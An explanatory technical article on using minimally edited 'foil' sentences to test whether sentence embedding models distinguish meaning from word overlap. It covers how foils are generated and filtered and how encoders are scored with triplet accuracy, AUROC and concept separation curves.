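# Minimally perturbed negatives as a test of whether sentence encoders track meaning

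## What is a minimally perturbed negative, and why use one to test a sentence encoder?

A minimally perturbed negative is a copy of a sentence with one small edit, such as a replaced word, that changes its meaning. Researchers use these copies to test sentence encoders, also called embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Search engines, question-answering systems and many other programs compare these lists to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. The test measures how much the encoder's numbers change between the original sentence and the edited copy.

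Take these three sentences:

- Anchor: *A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can reduce pain.*
- Paraphrase: *One Norwegian experiment from 2019 found this medicine able to ease pain.*
- Foil: *A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can increase pain.*

The anchor is the original sentence, and the paraphrase restates its meaning in other words. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) calls the edited copy a "foil", which is a handier name than "minimally perturbed negative". A foil is one kind of hard negative, a non-matching text that a system could easily mistake for a match.

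Token Jaccard measures the overlap between two sentences by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The anchor and the foil have twelve words each and share eleven, so together they contain thirteen distinct words and their overlap is 11/13, or 0.85. The anchor and the paraphrase also have twelve words each but share only "2019" and "pain", so their overlap is 2/22, or 0.09. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured a similar gap in sentences people wrote without a plan, with an overlap of about 0.72 for reversed instructions and 0.06 for faithful restatements.

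A program that only counted shared words would therefore pick the foil as the better match. An encoder that tracks meaning should put the paraphrase closer to the anchor. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets in which an encoder does this.

### From a sentence to a similarity score

Many sentence encoders start from a transformer, a neural network trained to guess hidden words in a large body of text. *Contrastive Learning-based Sentence Encoders Implicitly Weight Informative Words* (Kurita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes how these encoders turn a sentence into numbers. Each word enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers. The transformer's layers then adjust each word's vector based on the other words in the sentence. A final step, called pooling, reduces these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by taking the vector of a special summary token. The result is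 the embedding, which usually contains several hundred numbers, whatever the length of the sentence.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, *u* and *v*, is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and the bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and vectors at right angles have a cosine of 0.

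A transformer fresh from its word-guessing exercise gives poor sentence embeddings. Contrastive training improves them by pulling the embeddings of matching texts together and pushing those of non-matching texts apart. In the version that Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use, the training process tries to make the following quantity small for each anchor *a*, with matching text *p* and non-matching texts *n*:

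−log [ e^sim(*a*, *p*) / ( e^sim(*a*, *p*) + Σ e^sim(*a*, *n*) ) ]

Here sim is cosine similarity, and the sum is over the non-matching texts. The quantity shrinks as the anchor gets closer to its match relative to the non-matching texts.

What an encoder learns depends heavily on where its non-matching texts come from. Kurita and colleagues give the example of SimCSE, a widely used training method. In its unsupervised form, the match is the same sentence, passed through the network a second time with different parts randomly switched off, and the non-matches are random sentences from the corpus. These seldom share the anchor's topic, let alone all but one of its words. An encoder can therefore do well in this training by recognizing topic alone, and it gets almost no training in distinguishing "reduce pain" from "increase pain".

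### Why researchers expected encoders to fail

The suspicion predates sentence encoders and goes back to the distributional hypothesis, the assumption that words with similar meanings appear in similar contexts. Methods that learn word vectors from large bodies of text rely on this assumption, which works well for most words but breaks down for opposites. *Computing Lexical Contrast* (Mohammad, Dorr and colleagues, 2013) explains why, drawing on the linguist D. A. Cruse's observation that opposites share most of their properties but differ sharply along one dimension. A giant and a dwarf both eat, walk and think and differ only in height, so the two words appear in similar sentences. The paper found that strongly contrasting words had a higher average distributional similarity than synonyms. However, similarity varied so much within both groups that it could not be used to sort individual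 pairs.

Word vectors have the same problem. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of several words in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors. The five words closest to "expensive" include "cheaper" and "inexpensive", and the first neighbour listed for "east" is "west".

Those were fixed vectors, one per word, whereas a transformer adjusts each vector to its sentence. But training a transformer to guess hidden words still relies on the same hypothesis. In "the drug can ___ pain", both "reduce" and "increase" fit the gap. Truong and colleagues attribute the encoders' trouble with both antonyms and negation to the distributional hypothesis. Their example is MPNet, a strong encoder trained on a billion sentence pairs. It gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax"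 but only 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that global warming is real.

Pooling adds to the difficulty because it can favor shared words over shared meaning. In a crude model, every word has a vector of the same length at right angles to all the others, and the encoder averages them. The cosine between two twelve-word sentences is then the number of shared words divided by twelve. For the anchor and the foil above that is 11/12, or 0.92, and for the anchor and the paraphrase it is 2/12, or 0.17. Learned word vectors raise the paraphrase's cosine because "drug" and "medicine" lie close together, but they also raise the foil's because "reduce" and "increase" lie close together too.

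One word changes a sentence's embedding less as the sentence gets longer. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, a 2026 paper on checking text against a body of documents, gives an example using a 44-word sentence about American university grants. With the encoder SONAR, the cosine between two versions that differed only in "may" and "may very well" was 0.96. Adding a negation to one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

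The word "not" may get less weight in a sentence embedding than most words do. Kurita and colleagues estimated how much each word contributes to the embedding and compared this with the word's information gain, which measures how far its presence shifts the odds of the other words in the sentence. "Guitar" shifts them a good deal and "the" hardly at all. When the embedding came from the summary token of the transformer BERT, information gain explained none of the variation in word weights before SimCSE training and 32% after it. Training raised the weights of nouns such as "guitar" and "horse" and lowered that of "is". When the embedding was the average of BERT's word vectors, information gain already explained 24% of the variation, and training did not raise the figure. Since "not" appears in sentences on every topic, it should rank nearer to "the" than to "guitar". This is an inference,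 and some words with very low information gain, such as "with", kept roughly the same weight after training.

An encoder could still, in principle, carry a negation into the final embedding, because the transformer's layers let "not" alter the vectors of the words around it before pooling. Testing is the only way to find out whether a given encoder does this.

### Why ordinary benchmarks hid the problem

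The standard test of a sentence encoder is semantic textual similarity. People rate how alike the sentences in each pair are, the encoder gives each pair a cosine similarity, and the encoder's score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) measured how many words such pairs share, using ROUGE-1, a count of matching words scaled from 0 to 100. The pairs averaged 55.8 in one widely used benchmark and 61.2 in another, compared with 92.9 in their own set of minimally edited pairs. An encoder could therefore score well on a benchmark that hardly tests it on sentences that look alike but differ in meaning.

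Paraphrase datasets, in which a system has to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, had a more pronounced version of the flaw. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) examined Quora Question Pairs, a set of 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 pairs consisted of exactly the same words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. In such data, sharing many words is a good predictor of having the same meaning.

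Zhang and colleagues then trained a bag-of-words encoder, which registers only words and pairs of neighbouring words, and counted any pair of sentences with a cosine above 0.5 as a paraphrase. It classified 83.2% of the Quora pairs correctly. On new pairs from the same source, which shared nearly all their words but often differed in meaning, its accuracy was 29.0%. About 31% of the new pairs were paraphrases, so always answering "paraphrase" would have scored about as well. BERT, which read both sentences together and was the strongest system in the comparison, fell from 90.5% to 33.5%.

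### Where the method came from

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) presented SICK, an early large-scale collection of altered sentences, in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*. It contains about 10,000 pairs of English sentences, some of which its makers wrote using rules. Some of these rules changed the meaning, for example by adding a negation. Crowd workers rated how related the sentences in each pair were on a five-point scale and marked whether one entailed the other, contradicted it or did neither. The benchmark with the 61.2 average also comes from SICK, so a dataset can include small meaning-changing edits and still consist mostly of pairs with moderate overlap.

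PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) contains 108,463 sentence pairs that share nearly all their words, whether or not they are paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues introduce it with "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York", which have a token Jaccard of 1 but describe trips in opposite directions. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase, but their token Jaccard is only 4/7, or 0.57.

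Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommended that dataset makers edit items from their own test sets by hand, in small ways that change the right answer. The edits should be small because test data contain accidental clues. In one dataset of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears when one sentence entails the other, so a system that sees the word can guess that there is no entailment without understanding either sentence. A small edit leaves such clues in place but changes the right answer, so the clues no longer predict it. Across ten datasets, performance was lower on the edited items than on the originals, by up to 25%.

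Gardner and colleagues distinguish their method from adversarial examples, in which an attacker alters the input so that the system changes its answer although the right answer stays the same. They also wanted people to write the edits without watching a model's responses, because otherwise the items would reflect that model's quirks. They acknowledge that a contrast set can show that a system fails near a given example, but passing one doesn't confirm that the system has the ability being tested, since nobody can write every possible edit.

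The systems in that study were mostly classifiers and question-answering models. Chiang and colleagues applied the approach to sentence encoders on a large scale, with 6,000 minimal pairs and 60 encoders. Li and colleagues added a paraphrase for comparison, which makes the test harder because the encoder has to rank a sentence that shares few words with the original above one that shares many. This design also ties high word overlap to changed meaning, so a low score may partly reflect sensitivity to wording in general. *ALEE* (2026) continues this work, starting from edited English sentences to test encoders in other languages.

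### Five kinds of edit

Researchers have tried many edits, including swapping who does what to whom and replacing a word with a more general one ("penguin" with "bird"). Five kinds matter most here, and each can be applied to the anchor from the beginning.

| Edit | Anchor | Foil |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym swap | the drug can *reduce* pain | the drug can *increase* pain |
| Negation | the drug *can* reduce pain | the drug *cannot* reduce pain |
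| Causal strengthening | the drug *can* reduce pain | the drug *will* reduce pain |
| Entity replacement | a trial in *Norway* | a trial in *Portugal* |
| Number or date replacement | a *2019* trial | a *2009* trial |

Negation more often inserts a separate word, as when "I go to school" becomes "I do not go to school". Causal strengthening is the least familiar of the five. In *Causal Augmentation for Causal Sentence Classification*, Tan, Hazarika and colleagues (2021) used rules to strengthen causal claims in sentences from medical papers, for example by changing "may reduce the risk" to "will reduce the risk".

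Each edit in the table replaces one word, so every foil has the same overlap with the anchor, 0.85, but the effect on meaning varies widely. "Cannot" contradicts the anchor. "Will" makes a stronger claim that entails the one with "can". Changing Norway to Portugal describes a different trial, which could have found the same thing, so both sentences could be true.

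## How are the altered sentences generated, and how are faulty ones caught?

A test of sentence encoders needs thousands of foils, so researchers usually generate them with software. They use three main methods: rules that replace or insert words, edits to a graph of the sentence's meaning, and prompts to a large language model. A good foil changes the meaning in the intended way, leaves the other words alone and still reads like something a person might write. All three methods sometimes produce foils that fail one of these requirements, so researchers add checks, which also affect which kinds of foil end up in the test.

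### Word-level rules

The simplest method replaces individual words by rule. To make an antonym foil, a program labels each word's part of speech and picks a content word, such as "good" in "The trial had a good result". It looks the word up in WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense and lists opposites for some of them, and replaces it with the listed opposite: "The trial had a bad result." *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) uses a rule of this kind to turn correct definitions of words into incorrect ones.

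Other edits require more analysis of the sentence. Swapping who does what to whom requires a dependency parser, a program that identifies the subject and object of each verb. Replacing a name requires an entity recogniser, which finds the names of people, places and organisations. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for studying the inner workings of language models, includes both kinds of rule. Another of its rules replaces a word with one of the same part of speech, and checks that the model still processes the new word as a single unit of text, or token. This swap is easy to automate, but the rule does not control how the meaning changes.

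The difficulty with negation is where to put the "not". The anchor from the previous section has two verbs that a program could negate. "The trial did not show that the drug can reduce pain" leaves open whether the drug works, whereas "The trial showed that the drug cannot reduce pain" means that it doesn't. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, made four negated versions of each question in a test for language models by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means". They then evaluated each version for grammar, for ambiguity and for whether it otherwise kept the question's meaning. This gave them 105,048 examples.

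With word-level rules, researchers know exactly which words changed. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) uses this to make two altered versions of a sentence. One contains an inserted negation, and the other contains an insertion of the same length, at the same place, that preserves the meaning. If the negation moves the embedding further, the cause must be the content of the inserted token, not the amount of added text.

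### Editing a graph of the meaning

Li and colleagues' system, Sentence Smith, edits a representation of a sentence's meaning and then writes a new sentence from it. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph whose nodes stand for things, events and properties and whose edges stand for the relations between them. In the graph for "The snake bites the tiger", the node for biting has an edge labelled ARG0 to the snake, which does the biting, and an edge labelled ARG1 to the tiger, which is bitten. Negation adds an edge labelled "polarity". A passive version of the sentence has much the same graph, because AMR ignores word order and grammatical voice.

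The system works in four steps:

1. A parser, which is a neural network, converts the sentence into an AMR graph.
2. A rule edits the graph.
3. A second neural network, the generator, writes a sentence from the edited graph.
4. A third network compares the new sentence with the original and decides whether to keep it.

The last step uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. Li and colleagues kept a foil only if an NLI model gave a probability above 90% that it contradicted the original.

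They defined five rules, each applied to a randomly chosen target in the graph. The table below shows how each rule changes one of their sentences, "I'm happy that things are going so well".

| Edit | Change to the graph | Generated sentence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Add a polarity edge to "well" | I'm happy things aren't going so well for me | Kept |
| Role swap | Exchange "I" and "so" | So happy things are going so well for me | Dropped |
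| Antonym | Replace "go" with "stop" | I'm happy things are stopping so well | Kept |
| More general term | Replace "thing" with "attribute" | I'm happy the attributes are going so well | Dropped: neutral |
| Deletion | Remove "I" | Happy things are going so well | Dropped: 96.2% entailment |

Only two of the five foils survived. The role swap exchanged a person with an adverb, so it did not actually swap roles. *ALEE*, the 2026 successor to Sentence Smith, applies this rule only to the doer and the receiver of an action, and does not use deletion. The generator added the words "for me" to two of the foils, although nothing in the original corresponds to them.

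Li and colleagues started from the true paraphrase pairs in PAWS, which have an average token Jaccard of 0.90, and from pairs paraphrased by ChatGPT, which average 0.40. They altered one sentence of each pair and kept the other as the paraphrase. Filtering left 1,737 foils from PAWS and 11,456 from the ChatGPT set. The ChatGPT set is the harder test because the sentences in its pairs share fewer words.

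Two annotators then each checked 100 pairs from each set. They judged that the meaning had changed in 98% and 99% of the PAWS pairs and in 100% and 99% of the ChatGPT pairs. In the ChatGPT set, they rated the foil less fluent than the original in 42% and 45% of pairs and more fluent in 23% and 18%. In PAWS, they rated it less fluent in 34% and 41% of pairs and more fluent in 36% and 26%.

The annotators judged only whether the two sentences differed in meaning. Their judgments can show that a foil isn't a paraphrase, but not that the rule made the intended change and no other. Li and colleagues print fifteen example foils, and five contain a garbled or altered name. An antonym edit to "Jean-Marc Wenger, who lives in Klingau, found the gold" changed "found" to "lost" but also changed "Klingau" to "Klanau". In another example, deleting a node from "The reason for the crash is not known" removed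 the negation, so the foil states that the reason was known. The results count this foil as a deletion, although an encoder that misses the change has failed to detect negation.

The generator rewrites the whole sentence, so it can also reword parts that the rule left alone. When the rule negated "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it", the generator only added "don't", and the token Jaccard of anchor and foil is 0.91. In another pair, "a relatively easy plane to fly with good handling" became "is not a relatively easy flying plane that is well-handled". The full sentences in that pair have an overlap of only 0.32, hardly above the 0.23 between the anchor and its paraphrase. That foil is not minimal in any useful sense, and ranking it below the paraphrase is weak evidence that an encoder isn't misled by shared words.

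### Prompting a language model

The third method is to ask a large language model for a foil. Zhang, Lan and He (2023) did this in *Contrastive Learning of Sentence Embeddings from Scratch* to produce training data for encoders, a procedure they call SynCSE. For each sentence, they asked ChatGPT for a match and a hard negative. They wrote four prompts for the hard negatives, including one to revise the sentence by "swapping, changing, or contradicting some details" and another to give it an opposite or alternate meaning "by changing one or two specific elements".

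Each request used one of the four prompts, picked at random, and five worked examples from a pool of eighteen that GPT-4 had written for that prompt. Zhang, Lan and He varied the requests to imitate crowd workers, who interpret the same instructions differently and so write more diverse data.

The drawback is less control over the edit. "Some details" could be a name, a number, a verb or all of them, and the output doesn't show which the model chose. Only two of the four prompts instruct the model to keep the sentence's structure, so some of the results may be hard negatives without being foils. This matters less in training, where variety can help, than in a test meant to measure how an encoder handles one kind of change.

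A more specific prompt restores some control. Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, drew 1,200 words at random from WordNet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write sentences around them. For the antonym test, the model wrote a sentence containing the chosen word, then a second version with an earlier word replaced by its antonym. For the negation test, it inserted a negation before the chosen word. The instructions fixed both the type of edit and its rough position. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026), which generates non-matching documents for search engines, has a model break a query into separate requirements and then violate one of them, for example by describing events from 2017 when the query asks about 2019. Poor negatives lack such precise substitutions and tend to give generic background information instead.

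Michail, Clematide and Sennrich (2025), in *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples*, used language models to write test items for encoders. The best evidence on how often generated edits go wrong comes from neighbouring fields, however:

- *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) used a language model to introduce faults into the reasoning of research papers. Three postgraduate researchers checked the edits. They found that 90.2% damaged the paper's soundness as intended and 91.3% were plausible, but only 79.4% were minimal.
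- *RePair* (2026) edited items that an image-and-text search system had wrongly returned. Annotators checked 800 of the edited pairs that had already passed automatic selection. They judged 92.5% to be valid contrasts and 93.3% to be minimal.

Between 7% and 10% of the edits failed at their main purpose, and a fifth of the edits to research papers changed more than necessary. Single sentences are shorter and easier to edit than papers, so the rates for foils could be lower. But a test that sorts foils by type has a stricter requirement, because each foil must contain the right kind of change.

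### Typical faults

Faulty foils can wrongly lower or raise an encoder's score. If the edit leaves the meaning intact, an encoder loses a point for correctly placing the foil close to the anchor. If the foil is garbled or drifts far from the original wording, an encoder may place it far from the anchor for that reason and gain a point without detecting the intended change.

Dictionary-based edits often use the wrong sense of a word. WordNet lists opposites for each sense, but a simple program pools them, so it could turn "the right answer" into "the left answer". *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) measured how often this happens with synonyms, using a method that replaces words with WordNet synonyms to try to mislead a classifier without changing the meaning. In "I highly recommend it", "recommend" means to express a good opinion,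 so "commend" is a suitable replacement, but WordNet also offers "urge" for another sense. Of 26,600 replaced words, 75.4% received a synonym for the wrong sense and only 20.2% one for the right sense. The rate for antonyms may differ, but a lookup that pools senses can make the same mistake with them.

Even when the word sense is right, a dictionary antonym may not be the opposite in context. "Go" and "stop" are opposites, but the opposite of things going well is things going badly, so "things are stopping so well" is just odd. Likewise, the opposite of finding gold is failing to find it, and the foil in which Wenger "has lost gold" describes a different event. Both foils are usable because they differ in meaning from their anchors, but they are less informative about antonyms than their label implies.

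Ungrammatical output often comes from wrong word endings. WordNet lists words in their base form, so a program that doesn't restore the ending would turn "The drug reduced pain" into "The drug increase pain". Chiang and Lee found that a widely used grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms, so running one over the output is a weak safeguard. The graph method avoids most of these errors because the generator was trained on fluent text. In three checks of 200 pairs each, *ALEE* found 96% to 98% of its foils grammatical.

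Graph edits can instead produce grammatical nonsense, especially when they swap roles. One *ALEE* sentence is about a team looking for an effect that tidal forces between two galaxies would cause. In its foil, a tide "looks at" the effects and the team is "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". *ALEE* counts this as a valid test case because the meaning has changed. It is a weak test, though, because few of the original relations survive and an encoder could distinguish the foil by its strangeness without representing who did what.

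The most damaging fault is an edit that does not change the meaning, because it makes a correct encoder look wrong. For example, "Happy things are going so well" can be read as a casual way of saying "I'm happy that things are going so well", and the NLI model classified it as entailed. The same fault occurs when the generator fails to express the edit and the new sentence restates the old one.

### What the filter removes

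An NLI filter is good at catching edits that leave the meaning intact. It has to be a different kind of system from the encoders being tested, because a filter based on the cosine similarity of embeddings would rely on the ability the test is meant to measure. Chiang and Lee found that such filters let through replacements that changed the meaning.

A foil survives only if the NLI model detects the change and the filter accepts that kind of change. Requiring a contradiction favors edits that reverse a statement. Negations and antonyms make up about two-thirds of the surviving foils in both of Li and colleagues' sets, while substitutions of a more general term make up 5.0% in PAWS and 8.2% in the ChatGPT set.

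Such a filter could exclude several of the foils from the previous section. It should keep the one with "cannot" but drop the one with "will", which entails the anchor. It might well also drop the one about Portugal as neutral, even though both changes matter to a reader.

*ALEE* uses a looser rule. It rejects a foil if each sentence entails the other, or if the probability of entailment in either direction exceeds 0.8. Neutral pairs can therefore pass, which would let in the Portuguese trial but still exclude "will". The filter should also reject foils that successfully substitute a more general term, since "The snake bites the tiger" entails "The animal bites the tiger". *ALEE* acknowledges this conflict but keeps the rule because it was the best in trials at avoiding invalid foils. Of 1,012 English sentences in one of its datasets, 558 yielded a valid negation foil, 484 an antonym foil,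 334 a role swap and 216 a more general term. Some of the losses must have causes other than the filter, such as a word with no listed antonym.

The foils with more general terms that pass the filter may therefore be unusual. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, an auction house sold a gun belt that Jesse James had owned when he died. The edit replaced "sold" with the more general "gave up", but the generator also rearranged the sentence so that the auction house gave up the belt "when he died". This accidental change in timing may well have created the contradiction that got the foil through the filter.

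Li and colleagues tested how much the filter affects their results by building a second dataset from ChatGPT paraphrases. It used only foils that the NLI model classified as neutral with a probability of 50% to 80%, so that the two datasets shared no foils. The ranking of 29 encoders stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but the best encoder's triplet accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.73. The choice of filter thus seems to affect the scores more than the ranking. Part of the drop could also come from faulty foils, since the NLI model classified these pairs with less confidence.

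Checking only the foils that pass a filter can't show what the filter rejected. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives a rare estimate for a filter that uses large language models as judges. The judges assessed 529 pairs of reviews, already labelled by human annotators, in which an edit was supposed to change the opinion of the food or the service. The filter rejected 84% of the failed edits, raising the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. But it also rejected half of the correct edits, partly because of poor fluency or other changes that the human labels didn't cover.

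The judges also let through 52% to 88% of the minor factual changes the researchers had planted, because the filter is designed to allow small changes. A misspelled town, as in the Wenger example, could easily pass such a check.

### How the three methods compare

| | Word-level rules | Graph edits | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Exact words and position | Type of change, though the wording may shift | Depends on the prompt |
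| Fluency | Poor when the sense or word ending is wrong | Often worse than the original | Usually good |
| Cost | Very low | Low | Higher |
| Coverage | Changes that a rule can express | Changes that AMR records | Any change that a prompt can describe |

Word-level rules suit edits with a fixed form, such as replacing a number or a name or inserting "not" after "can". They keep the overlap between anchor and foil constant, which makes scores easier to interpret. Graph edits work better for changes that depend on sentence structure, because the generator adjusts the grammar after a swap. They also run on small neural networks, so Li and colleagues can produce new foils with little compute to test an encoder on sentences it hasn't seen in training. Prompting a language model can produce changes that are hard to write as a rule, but someone then has to check that the model made the requested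 change.

Graph edits are also limited by language, because reliable AMR parsers and generators exist mainly for English. AMR also leaves out tense, so no edit to the graph can turn "will reduce" into "reduced". *ALEE* works around the language limit by editing only the English half of a pair of translations. The encoder then has to match the sentence in the other language to either the original English sentence or the foil. This covers more than 275 languages with only an English parser, but it can test only distinctions that the English sentence expresses.

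## How is an encoder scored, and which sentence should lie closer?

Researchers run an encoder on every anchor, paraphrase and foil, then reduce the resulting cosine similarities to a score. Most use triplet accuracy or AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Concept Separation Curves, a method from April 2026, does not use paraphrases. All three rest on the assumption that a foil should lie further from the anchor than a sentence with the same meaning. Human ratings of sentence pairs broadly support this assumption, but differ on how far away a contradicting sentence should lie.

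### Triplet accuracy

For an anchor *s*, a paraphrase *p* and a foil *f*, let sim(*s*, *p*) and sim(*s*, *f*) be the cosines that the encoder gives. Li and colleagues define triplet accuracy over a set *T* of triplets as

triplet accuracy = (1 / |*T*|) Σ I[ sim(*s*, *p*) > sim(*s*, *f*) ]

Here |*T*| is the number of triplets, and I[…] is 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as a failure. Random guessing would score about 0.5. A score well below that means the encoder consistently places the foil closer.

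The table below applies this to the anchor "A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can reduce pain". The cosines are invented.

| Sentence compared with the anchor | Invented cosine |
|---|---|
| Foil: *A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can increase pain.* | 0.93 |
| Distant paraphrase: *One Norwegian experiment from 2019 found this medicine able to ease pain.* | 0.78 |
| Close paraphrase: *A 2019 trial in Norway showed that the drug can ease pain.* | 0.95 |

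The encoder fails if the triplet contains the distant paraphrase, whose similarity to the anchor (0.78) is lower than the foil's (0.93). It passes with the close paraphrase. The encoder, anchor and foil are the same in both cases, so the result depends on the paraphrase as much as on the encoder. The close paraphrase also shares as many words with the anchor as the foil does, as in tests that hold word overlap equal.

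Something similar happens with real encoders on Li and colleagues' two sets, one with high-overlap PAWS paraphrases and the other with more varied ChatGPT paraphrases. The encoder komninos, which averages fixed word vectors, had a triplet accuracy of 0.91 on the PAWS set and 0.33 on the ChatGPT set. LaBSE, a multilingual encoder, ranked first of 29 encoders on the PAWS set with 0.97 but nineteenth on the ChatGPT set with 0.55. The two sets also have different anchors and foils, so the paraphrases may not explain the whole drop. Still, a triplet accuracy is hard to interpret without a description of the paraphrases used.

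Triplet accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gap. The close paraphrase above scores only 0.02 higher than the negative, but this counts as much as a lead of 0.50. Triplet accuracy also doesn't show whether a cosine of 0.93 means the same thing for different anchors, because it only compares sentences that share an anchor.

### AUROC

AUROC makes that comparison. It ignores the triplets and puts all the anchor–paraphrase pairs into one pool, *P*, and all the anchor–foil pairs into another, *N*. It then compares every pair in *P* with every pair in *N*:

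AUROC = (1 / (|*P*| × |*N*|)) Σ Σ ( I[ sim(*x*) > sim(*y*) ] + ½ I[ sim(*x*) = sim(*y*) ] )

The sums run over every pair *x* in *P* and every pair *y* in *N*, and sim(*x*) is the cosine between the two sentences in *x*. The result is the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase pair has a higher cosine than a randomly chosen foil pair, with ties counting as half.

Suppose one anchor has a cosine of 0.95 with its paraphrase and 0.93 with its foil, and another has 0.80 with its paraphrase and 0.70 with its foil. Each paraphrase scores higher than its own foil, so triplet accuracy is 1. AUROC compares every paraphrase with every foil, and it is 0.75 because one of the four comparisons fails: the second anchor's paraphrase (0.80) scores lower than the first anchor's foil (0.93). No single cutoff could accept both paraphrases and reject both foils, which matters for software that treats any cosine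 above a fixed threshold as a match.

Most of the comparisons in an AUROC are between pairs from different triplets. Li and colleagues' ChatGPT set has 11,456 triplets, which give about 131 million comparisons between a paraphrase pair and a foil pair. Only 11,456 of these compare pairs from the same triplet.

A low AUROC can be hard to interpret, because an encoder could rank every triplet correctly and still lose points if its cosines vary with sentence length or topic. For example, foils of long sentences tend to have higher cosines, because one changed word matters less in them. AUROC also depends only on the order of the cosines, so an encoder that gave every paraphrase 0.99 and every foil 0.98 would have a perfect AUROC of 1.

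The two scores are usually close. Sentence-t5-large, the best encoder on the ChatGPT set, had a triplet accuracy of 0.82 and an AUROC of 0.79. On the PAWS set, all 29 encoders had a lower AUROC than triplet accuracy. On the ChatGPT set, the six encoders with a triplet accuracy below 0.5 had a slightly higher AUROC than triplet accuracy; komninos had an AUROC of 0.36 and a triplet accuracy of 0.33. Comparisons between unrelated anchors probably add noise, which pulls both high and low scores towards 0.5.

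Li and colleagues write that it is hard to tell which measure is better for choosing an encoder, so they rank encoders by the harmonic mean of the two scores, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*). This mean is closer to the lower score, so an encoder needs to do well on both to rank high.

### Concept Separation Curves

Triplet accuracy and AUROC both need paraphrases, which someone has to write or generate and then check. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri avoid this in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* by using the paired insertions from the previous section, with an article as the harmless one. Their method has four steps:

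1. List every position in front of a word in the sentence. Combine each position with "not" to get possible negations, and with "a" and "the" to get possible controls. For Dutch sentences, use "niet" for the negations and "de" and "het" for the controls.
2. Shuffle each list and make up to three negated sentences and three control sentences.
3. Compute the cosine between the original sentence and each new one.
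4. Repeat this for a whole corpus and plot the cosines as two smoothed curves, one for the negations and one for the controls.

If the encoder tracks meaning, the control curve should lie near 1 and the negation curve further to the left. To measure how well the curves separate, the researchers first scale each one so that its heights add up to 1. They divide the height *d*ᵢ at each point *i* on the cosine axis by the sum of all the heights:

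norm(*d*, *i*) = *d*ᵢ / Σ *d*ⱼ

They then add up the lower of the two curves at every point:

shared area = Σ min( norm(control, *i*), norm(negation, *i*) )

The shared area is 0 if the curves don't overlap and 1 if they coincide. As an invented example, suppose that 80% of the control cosines lie between 0.9 and 1.0 and 20% between 0.8 and 0.9. Of the negation cosines, 20% lie between 0.9 and 1.0, 30% between 0.8 and 0.9, and 50% below 0.8. The smaller percentages in each range are 20%, 20% and 0%, which add up to a shared area of 0.4.

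The table shows the shared area for five of the systems in the study. The skill phrases are 4,738 short Dutch descriptions of job skills, such as "giving orders".

| System | Dutch skill phrases | Short Dutch web sentences | All Dutch web sentences | Short English web sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroNLP | 0.0221 | 0.0861 | 0.2925 | 0.8056 |
| LaBSE | 0.1984 | 0.4632 | 0.5168 | 0.3588 |
| TF-IDF | 0.2993 | 0.7684 | 0.9449 | 0.6015 |
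| FastText (Dutch) | 0.6652 | 0.6825 | 0.7402 | 0.8809 |
| MPNET | 0.9756 | 0.9813 | 0.9874 | 0.9496 |

GroNLP, a transformer trained on Dutch, separated negations from controls almost completely on the skill phrases, placing the negations further from the original. It did much worse on English, and both GroNLP and LaBSE separated the two groups less well when sentences were longer.

On the skill phrases, FastText, an older method based on word vectors, wrongly placed sentences with "niet" closer to the original than sentences with an extra article. The shared area doesn't reflect this error because it measures only how much the two curves overlap. As Keuren and colleagues acknowledge, an encoder that gave every negation a similarity near 1 and every control a similarity near −1 would get a perfect 0. AUROC, with the controls as the matching pairs, would be 0 for that encoder and 1 if the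 two sets of similarities were swapped.

Low overlap can also be misleading, as TF-IDF shows. TF-IDF represents a sentence by its word counts and gives rare words more weight, so it has no information about what "niet" means or which words it modifies. Yet its curves on the skill phrases overlapped less than FastText's and MPNET's. That separation can only come from how common "niet" and the articles are in the corpus. Low overlap is therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents negation, unless it is well below the overlap that word frequency alone produces.

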